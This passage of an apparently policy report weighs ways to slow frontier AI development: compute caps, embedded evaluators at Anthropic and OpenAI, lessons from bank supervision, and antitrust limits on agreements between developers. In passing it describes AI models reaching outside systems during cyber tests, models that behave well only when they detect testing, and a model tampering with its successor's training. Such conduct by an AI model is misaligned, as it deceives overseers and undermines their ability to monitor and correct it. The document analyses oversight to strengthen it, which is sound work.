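When rivals are close, a rule that costs one of them a few extra weeks can change who leads. The options differ in how likely they are to do this:

| Option | Treatment of companies | Who has an advantage | Room for favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Same for all | The leader on the day it starts | Little, apart from the choice of dates |
| Compute minimums | Same percentages | Companies with more chips and customers | Little, but officials could overlook mislabelled work |
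| Nine-month rule | Same wait | Companies with better old models and more human researchers | Some, over what counts as AI research |
| Risk cap | Same maximum, separate assessments | Companies with better safety evidence, or better persuasion | The most |

An announced pause would give companies a reason to finish as much work as possible before it began. Unless Congress acted quickly or applied the rule to training already under way, companies could compete most recklessly in the months before the pause.

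Equal percentages keep the companies' relative sizes the same. If each company could use 5% of its chips for capabilities work, a company with a million chips could use 50,000 and one with 300,000 could use 15,000. The smaller company would be no further behind in relative terms, but it would find it harder to catch up by concentrating everything on research. The law could instead let every company use the same number of chips for this work. That would help smaller developers and restrict the largest ones most, which the largest ones would presumably resist.

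Having too few customers can limit a company's work on capabilities as much as having too few chips. Suppose two companies have a million chips each, but the second has enough customers for only 400,000. If idle chips do not count and at least 70% of the chips in use must serve customers, the second company can run about 571,000 in total. It can then use 5% of those, or about 29,000 chips, for capabilities, while its rival can use 50,000. It could attract more customers by cutting prices, which would benefit them but be expensive for the company. A new laboratory with investors but no product could use almost no chips.

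The risk cap can put one of two equal rivals behind, by accident or design. If assessors put one company at 0.9% and the other at 1.1%, only the second has to stop. A one-month stop sets a company back about 1.2 index points, more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in September. The AI Futures Project considers this option the most vulnerable to a malicious government, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. Officials could also take bribes to ignore a breach of the compute minimums, but the logs would contain clearer evidence.

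A common cap on capability compute therefore seems the best place to start among close rivals. It resembles the common rule in Gan's model. A waiting period could follow as AI takes over more of the research. The risk cap might become useful once assessors have a method that gives similar answers when different experts apply it.

### Better algorithms, stored-up progress and lost benefits

Better algorithms let a company do more with the same chips, and Kaplan writes that they have been the main source of recent gains in capability. A limit on the size of training runs would miss much of this progress. A cap on the compute used for all capability research would also cover the experiments that companies use to find better algorithms, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for research. The cap would have to tighten over time. If compute grows 2.8-fold in a year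 and algorithms become three times as efficient, a company needs only about 1.2% of its compute to do what took 10% a year earlier. A cap that low would be smaller than the estimated error in the accounts, so compute limits would probably work for only a year or two.

Progress could also build up during a slowdown and arrive all at once afterwards. Lifland calls one form of this "software overhang". If a law delays only training runs, researchers keep finding better methods, and the next permitted run uses all of them. Thieves or foreign rivals could steal the unused methods in the meantime. Limiting the research as well as the training reduces this problem.

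The limit does not reduce the number of chips. A company that goes from 5% back to 66% immediately multiplies its capability compute by 13, and by more if it bought chips during the slowdown. The 70% minimum might pay for those chips, since it makes companies sell more to customers. The simplest protection is to raise the limit gradually. If the permitted share doubled every six months, it would take about 22 months to get from 5% to 66%, and regulators could stop raising it at any point.

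Slowing down also postpones the benefits of better AI. Amodei, who supports pacing, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI brings cures forward, a year's delay will mean that some people die who could have been saved. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause could set progress back by much more than a year, because recent progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which a pause would probably end, and restarting would be difficult. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, had argued the opposite earlier that month. She thinks that people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable, and that too little regulation would do far more harm than too much.

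Grace is more convincing about whether development would ever restart, because the knowledge and most of the chips would still exist. But investors might well demand higher returns after a pause, which could slow development for years. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position, but sees pacing as different because governments could adjust the speed as security and institutions improve. A compute cap also lets companies keep selling to customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers get more than twice as much compute as before, so hospitals and laboratories could use existing models much more while they waited for better ones.

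## Inspection inside the companies

A compute cap or a waiting period works only if somebody outside the company can check what happens inside. Inspection is useful even without such limits, since a company may overlook a problem or have reasons to keep quiet about it. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give embedded evaluators employee-like access. The terms of that access determine what the evaluators can find out, and the two companies' terms differ a lot.

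### What an inspector needs to see

Until recently, outside groups mostly tested a model's final checkpoint, the version about to be released. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model can also do harm while only employees use it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring programs cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may prove little.

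An inspector needs records of training runs, including checkpoints from different stages and the tasks and graders that the company used. The inspector also needs to know which models staff use internally and what those models can access. Incident records should include near misses. Records of safety decisions should show what warnings executives received and why they went ahead.

Anthropic's search for its own incidents illustrates why inspectors need more than a company's summaries. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models got into real outside systems because a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. The search missed some transcripts, including the fourth case, from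 January. Anthropic noticed the gap only in August, while assembling material for METR. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

METR's involvement helped here before METR had read anything. An inspector who had asked only for a list of known incidents would have received three. No team can read all 481 million transcripts. Six people each reading 100 a day would get through about 140,000 in a year, or 0.03%. Inspectors have to use software to select what they read, so they should be able to run their own searches as well as the company's.

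### Levels of access

| Access | What the outsider gets | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Safety frameworks, risk reports, incident notices | Anything the company leaves out |
| Tests before release | A nearly finished model | Training, internal use, decisions |
| Document review | Internal reports, sometimes with answers from staff | Records the company did not select |
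| Limited embedding | Chosen models, data and staff for a set period | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Employee-like access | Internal tools and continuing contact with staff | What the company restricts or nobody writes down |

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the testers examined areas including deception, cyberattacks and the model's ability to work alone for long periods. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic went further and provided internal material, written answers and interviews with staff. This let the reviewers question the company's reasoning, but they still depended on the company to tell them what material existed.

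### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two more evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

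OpenAI began its programme a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a narrower task:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models try to undermine the people and systems that control them.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and plans a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
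- Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and cheating.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The published terms allow a comparison of three of the arrangements:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
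|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk staff | Selected models, training records and monitoring data | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Who redacts | Anthropic, within set categories | OpenAI, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI, for non-public information |
| What evaluators may say about limits | That redactions occurred and whether findings depend on them | How redactions and missing evidence affect conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined and how that mattered |

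Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member involved and decides on any request for more access. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can complain directly to that committee. However, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if it found that such a model deceived its developers, it could tell the committee but not the public.

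Under a different restriction, Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for part of a training run. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the logs are outside Apollo's scope, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes it hard for Apollo to use what it learns in the most informative conversations.

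OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. By early December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

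An evaluator who may look only where the company has agreed is unlikely to find a problem the company has not thought of, which defeats part of the purpose of inspection. Still, a pilot may reasonably start small, and outsiders know much more about the limits OpenAI set because the evaluators negotiated the right to describe them.

### Safety cases and METR's review of Anthropic

A safety case gives an inspector specific claims to check. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model: that training did not reward it for undermining its developers, that strong tests find no tendency to do so, that it never tried to during internal use, and that its reasoning would have revealed any attempt. Checking the first claim requires access to training data, and checking the third requires access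 to internal transcripts, so tests of a finished model cannot establish either.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a longer argument with eight main claims about misalignment. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across many situations. But it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such misalignment. The argument therefore depends heavily on the models being either aligned or too weak to do great damage.

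An invented example shows why it matters which of the two it is. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is misaligned in this way, a 5% chance that it is capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail. Multiplying these gives an overall risk of 0.04%. If the evidence of alignment is poor and the true chance of misalignment is 20%, the risk is 0.4%. But if the next model has the same 20% chance of misalignment and is certain to be capable of causing a catastrophe, the risk rises to 8%.

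In October, METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's report and asked whether the risk of catastrophic harm from the misalignment of Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report, because METR had agreed to the review before receiving employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

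METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were strong. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

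So METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with much of its argument. Reassurance that depends on models' limited capabilities stops being valid as the models improve, and Anthropic released a record-setting model three weeks after the review. METR's judgement about monitoring is also a good reason to give reviewers access to unredacted documents, since readers of the public report would have been too optimistic.

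Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could verify. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because training taught it to pass them. Newer models are also harder to monitor than older ones.

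Her objection applies mainly to the overall claim that a model is safe. Inspectors can already check many simpler facts. Mowshowitz reports, for example, that OpenAI recently worked with METR on a stress test of its monitors. Such a test can reveal gaps in a company's monitoring even if nobody can yet prove that a model is aligned.

### What bank examiners catch and miss

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators. At the largest American banks, examiners from the Federal Reserve or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency work on site all year. They have a legal right to see the bank's records. If a bank does not fix the problems they find, their agency can fine it or restrict its business. In 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff had opened accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017.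 It lifted that limit in 2025.

There is good evidence that supervision reduces risk. In 1983, a regional office that supervised savings institutions moved from Little Rock to Dallas and lost most of its supervisory staff. The institutions in its region then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*).

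But in two cases, bank examiners had evidence of a problem and did too little about it, which more access would not have solved. The OCC's review found that its examiners at Wells Fargo knew in 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints related to sales incentives and did not fully investigate them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to the Federal Reserve.

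Examiners can also come to see things as the bank does, which is one form of regulatory capture. David Beim of Columbia University found in a 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that its supervisors deferred too much to banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compares state and federal supervisors who took turns examining the same banks. The federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. The researchers found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Concern for the local economy explained more of the difference. Officials who think their country needs its AI companies to win could be lenient for a similar reason.

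Evaluators at AI companies are in a weaker position than bank examiners because the company can dismiss them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and too many social ties to the people it assesses, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

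Gyges is right about authority, but the argument about independence is less conclusive, because METR published severe criticism in October while Anthropic held a veto. Embedded evaluators also have one advantage over bank examiners, which is that METR can publish its findings while there is still time to act. Bank examiners' findings are normally confidential, and the public learned of Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings after the bank had failed.

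### Why a small number of companies helps and hurts

With only a few frontier developers, close supervision is affordable. Three teams of 20 evaluators, at $500,000 a person per year, would cost $30 million a year. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A regulator could also ask each company for a safety case that fits its own models and procedures, which would be impractical if there were hundreds of developers.

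A supervisor with access to several companies can compare them. If evaluators planted the same 100 violations at two companies, and one company's monitors caught 90 and the other's 60, the second would have to explain the difference. But comparison requires consistent methods. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, points out that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. So two companies could get different results mainly because the testers used different software.

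However, a small industry supports few independent experts. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect the oversight of both. An evaluator that holds confidential information from several rivals is also an attractive target for thieves. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models earlier in 2026, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

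Evaluators depend on a few companies for access. If one of three developers stops cooperating, an evaluator loses a third of the companies it can inspect, while the developer can invite another evaluator. METR ran a pilot assessment of four companies early in 2026. According to a reader's comment on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave silently at any time and that it had held back some unflattering claims to preserve relationships. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but such dependence is a serious weakness in an inspector. METR also receives free access and tokens from the companies for its research.

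### What would make oversight adequate

Evaluators are independent only if they can offend a company without risking their income or job prospects. An agency could choose the evaluators and pay them from a public fund, financed by a compulsory fee on developers, so that no company could reward a lenient one. It would also help to bar evaluators from working for a company for a year or two after assessing it, though this would make recruiting them harder in such a small field.

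Evaluators also need the legal power to compel companies to cooperate. An inspector who has to request each file shows the company what she is looking for, and the company can refuse. A law could entitle evaluators to all relevant records and to private interviews with any employee, and make it an offence to mislead them. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, one of whom had been the technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face incident. Such powers matter because other employees may now hesitate to speak frankly to outsiders, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

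The company should not make the final decision on redactions. Some secrecy is justified, but Anthropic's redactions removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment of research acceleration. An official with security clearance and no stake in the company could decide disputed cases. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That delay is sensible for a security flaw, provided the law sets a deadline.

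Finally, someone must be required to act on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Sending findings to a board committee helps, but its members serve the organisation under inspection. A law could require a regulator to respond to each serious finding within 30 days, either by ordering a remedy or by explaining publicly why none is needed. The regulator would also need the power to stop training or internal use, because otherwise the company could do nothing until the next report.

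Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. These subjects cover much of what evaluators now lack, but they don't include a duty to act on findings, and supervision failed at that step at Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank.

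## Agreements between competitors, antitrust law and regulatory capture

No American regulator can yet order the frontier developers to slow down, but they could agree among themselves to do so. Embedded evaluators could check that each company kept its promise. Antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, may make such an agreement illegal.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all publicly backed Amodei's first essay on pacing on 12 September 2026, the day it appeared. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over what they called an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

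The claim looks weak. Praising an essay is not clearly an agreement, and within two months Google and Anthropic both released much stronger models. The lawsuit also cites the July statement by AI employees, but that statement asked the government to act, and American courts have generally protected joint lobbying since 1961. Still, the companies were sued after doing little more than talking.

### What the law forbids

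Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few types as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. These include price-fixing and agreements to limit output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could see a coordinated pause as a limit on output.

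Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their loss. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an agreed 90-day delay made the service worth 10% less. Together they lose $60 million and can recover $180 million. A frontier developer could afford that, but its lawyers would also have to consider claims by business customers and state attorneys general, and years in court.

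Safety is a poor defence against an antitrust claim. An engineers' association barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies therefore cannot easily defend an agreement to slow AI development by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, though that argument is a large part of the case for pacing.

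Developers would have a better chance if they argued that the agreement improves the product. In 1984 the Supreme Court described limits on output as ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason to college football because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things. Developers could say that customers want safe models and that no company can do enough safety work while its rivals race. Felstead adds that a court might be more lenient because AI's worst risks fall mainly on people who are not party to any deal. But the engineers lost their case even though they also claimed to be protecting quality.

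In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case involved no price-fixing, so it could be used against an agreement to pace AI development, although the carmakers' agreement held back cleaner exhaust, while pacing is meant to allow time for safety improvements.

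European law lets companies justify any type of restriction if they show that it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A short delay tied to a specific danger might meet these conditions, but an open-ended limit on research probably would not.

### Three agreements, from safest to riskiest

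Suppose A, B and C are the three leading developers. A discovers a way to make its model explain how to produce a nerve agent, suspects that the other models have the same flaw, and tells B and C. Courts would apply the rule of reason, and the benefit of the warning is obvious. But A could break the law by revealing more than the flaw, because exchanging information can be illegal even if nobody fixes a price, according to ProMarket, a publication about competition policy. A should describe the flaw without disclosing its own release dates or the abilities of its unreleased models.

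Companies hold back even from fairly safe exchanges. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has tried to help members deal with Chinese developers that train on the outputs of American models. Its director testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify this practice, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes the testimony in support of a bill that its authors helped to shape. That gives them a reason to emphasise the problem, but the director was describing his own members' behaviour.

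A, B and C could also agree on a common test of whether their models help people make biological weapons. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to safety standards too, but they look at who wrote them. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote an American fire-safety code and vote to keep plastic conduit out of it. The proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies.

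A, B and C would reduce their antitrust risk if they published the test, let smaller developers help design it and left each company to decide what to do with its results. The risk would rise sharply if they agreed not to release a model that fails, because that agreement would limit output. If they also persuaded cloud companies not to serve a developer that refuses the test, a court might call that a boycott.

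Finally, suppose A, B and C agree to postpone their next training runs by 90 days. This agreement carries the most antitrust risk of the three, because its whole purpose is to delay better models. Felstead notes that commitments, notifications, verification and penalties make a pause effective but also prove that an agreement exists. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court, but no company could rely on it.

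Anthropic's six-week delay carries little antitrust risk because the company decided on it alone. Offering to wait if rivals also wait is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, has sometimes acted against invitations to collude that nobody accepted.

### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed plan for an agreed stop predates most of this debate. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that one company's dangerous test result should make the others stop as well:

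1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer and any outside investigators find out what went wrong and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

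The scheme comes in four versions. The last column of the table follows Felstead's analysis:

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when to resume | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Whistleblowers and the public | Each developer | Low |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | The developers together | High |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor used by all | The auditor | Medium |
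| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Very low |

Alaga and Schuett considered the mutual auditor the most promising version for now and wanted a legal requirement eventually. They said they were not antitrust experts, but suggested that developers make their commitments independently, avoid telling each other about plans to pause, let the auditor pass on news of failed tests, and not retaliate against a company that stays out.

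Felstead is less confident about the auditor, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Courts have found conspiracies in separate contracts with a shared middleman, as when Apple arranged e-book prices with several publishers. If each developer signs with the auditor only because its rivals are signing too, having a separate contract may not protect it from a similar finding.

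Alaga and Schuett also saw that a leader could trigger a pause dishonestly to hold its rivals back. A company that has just finished a training run loses less from a pause than a rival in the middle of one. A trailing company might want a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett recommended transparent tests and whistleblower protection, which would help. But much would still depend on the word "similar", which they left undefined. A broad reading would stop the whole industry, while a narrow one would let rivals continue after changing a few details.

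Later proposals contain many of the same parts. Anthropic's 2026 conditions for a pause also include an agreed trigger and end point. Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss would work as a trigger, with better monitoring as the condition for continuing. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it close to a mutual auditor, but it cannot order either developer to stop. The main change is that pacing would slow developers down before a model fails a test, whereas Alaga and Schuett's proposal lets them go at full speed until one does.

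### Legal routes

If Congress ordered every frontier developer to wait 90 days, a company that waited would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. Felstead calls such a mandate the cleanest solution but also the least likely in the near term.

A **statutory exemption** would let companies make their own agreements. Other industries have precedents for this. International airline alliances, for example, often coordinate their flights under immunity from the US government (Kallay, 2025, *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Dina Kallay Delivers Virtual Remarks*). American Airlines and JetBlue tried something similar within the United States without immunity, and the Justice Department successfully sued them.

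In July, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced an antitrust exemption for AI. Their bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect companies that share information about serious AI risks or agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI. The listed risks include weapons, loss of human oversight, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes another listed risk substantially more likely.

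Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before they began a delay, but they would not need its approval. In court, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was their "exclusive purpose", though an insubstantial part of the action could serve another aim. This test is demanding because a delay could also save each company a lot of money. Even if they proved both, the attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the risks overall.

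The Defense Production Act offers a third route, **voluntary agreements**. If the government finds a threat to national defence, it can invite companies to cooperate and give them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work, and officials attend the meetings. In 2020 the government used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment during the pandemic. The power does not expire, unlike most others in the Act. A slowdown is an odd fit for the Act, but the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement to prevent large cyberattacks could plausibly qualify.

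Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. These letters often take months, so reviewing a 90-day delay could take longer than the delay. A letter also does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so the subscribers who sued in September could have sued even if the companies had received a favorable one.

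None of these American routes binds the European Commission, which can act against agreements made elsewhere if they affect competition in Europe. An agreement on a worldwide delay would therefore also need a justification under Article 101.

### What happened to these routes in 2026

In February the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on new guidance for cooperation between competitors (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). They had withdrawn the previous guidelines in late 2024. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear protection for AI safety work. The International Center for Law & Economics proposed protecting research collaborations whose members together have up to 25% of the market. That would help small developers, but A, B and C would almost certainly be over the limit.

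Senators also tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that they had secured one there earlier in the year. But the administration's public comments became hostile after Amodei asked for help in September. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. The next month, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported a similar reaction from the administration to a request for a broad exemption.

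Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance or review letters issued promptly. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Guidance would probably be enough for developers to share safety findings or design a common test. It would protect them much less if they agreed to a delay, because private plaintiffs could still sue.

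Congress could act faster than it usually does, but it was slow in the closest precedent. The antitrust agencies issued guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks in April 2014, and Congress passed an antitrust exemption 20 months later. At the recent rate of progress, the best models would gain about 23 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in that time.

### The capture objection

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Frontier AI looks vulnerable to capture because a few companies have most of the expertise, they run many of the tests, and their own safety practices are the obvious model for a law.

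Strict rules also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $50 million. A limit on the speed of development would help the leaders further by making them harder to overtake. Ferguson suspects that regulation would keep newcomers out while an antitrust exemption let the established companies stop competing with each other.

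Pacing would also solve a practical problem for cartels, which often collapse because members can cheat without the others knowing. Embedded evaluators and audited reports on computing would let each developer confirm that its rivals had cut back on research. All of them could then save billions of dollars without fear of falling behind, even if they were all honest about the danger.

Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. The government would require rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public. He expects evaluators either to earn salaries that make them dependent on the industry or to eventually apply for jobs at the companies they assess. He compares them to Arthur Andersen,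 the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

These are good reasons not to let the companies write the rules, but they do not show that rules are unnecessary. A rule can benefit Anthropic and the public at the same time, since a common limit lets every company take precautions without being overtaken. OpenAI and Google have backed pacing as well, which they would be unlikely to do if its main effect were to keep Anthropic ahead of them. (Their support does nothing to rule out an arrangement that protects all three from everyone else.)

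A cap on capability research also differs from an ordinary cartel in its effect on customers. Cartels usually restrict sales to raise prices. A developer under a cap would have more chips available to serve customers, so existing models could become cheaper. Customers would still lose by waiting longer for better models, but a regulator could check whether prices were falling.

### Common rules without company control

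The companies disagree about how much control the government should have. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared plans by three AI leaders, including Amodei, for bodies that would set standards and could restrict dangerous models. They differed on whether the government should be the only final referee. If companies have votes on such a body, they can limit each other's products under its name. Several features would make a common rule harder for them to turn to their own advantage:

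- A public body sets the limit and can tighten or loosen it. Companies provide evidence but have no vote.
- Companies send confidential data to evaluators or officials, not to each other. Rivals learn whether a company has complied, but not its prices, release dates or training methods.
- The rule covers a company only when it gets close to the frontier, and a newcomer can comply without already having millions of customers. The proposal to reserve 70% of computing for customers fails this test.
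- The limit expires unless the public body publishes reasons for renewing it.
- Companies remain liable for harm, and they may not punish a developer for refusing to join a voluntary scheme.

Anthropic's June framework protects newcomers fairly well because it exempts small developers, but it is weaker on independence because companies would generally hire their own evaluators.

The Schiff-Banks bill has larger gaps. It would keep companies' notices to the Justice Department secret, so neither customers nor smaller rivals could see what the leading companies had told officials about a planned delay. It sets no maximum length for a delay. Its explicit ban on price-fixing and boycotts covers information sharing but not delays, for which the bill would have to rely on the "exclusive purpose" test. Congress could make a summary of each notice public, extend the ban to delays, and end each exemption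 after 90 days unless the Justice Department renewed it.

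## Developers beyond the regulator's reach

American law can slow Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. If the American companies slowed down for long enough, the Chinese ones would overtake them. The most dangerous models would then exist anyway, at companies American inspectors cannot enter.

This objection applies more to limits on pace than to oversight, which need not delay a company's internal progress much. How serious it is depends on how far behind the Chinese developers are and how fast they would go if the Americans slowed down.

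### How large the gap is

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, though the gap varied from four to 14 months between 2023 and the end of 2025.

In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyberattacks, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Using a statistical method similar to the one behind the Epoch index, CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the gap appeared to be only two months. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

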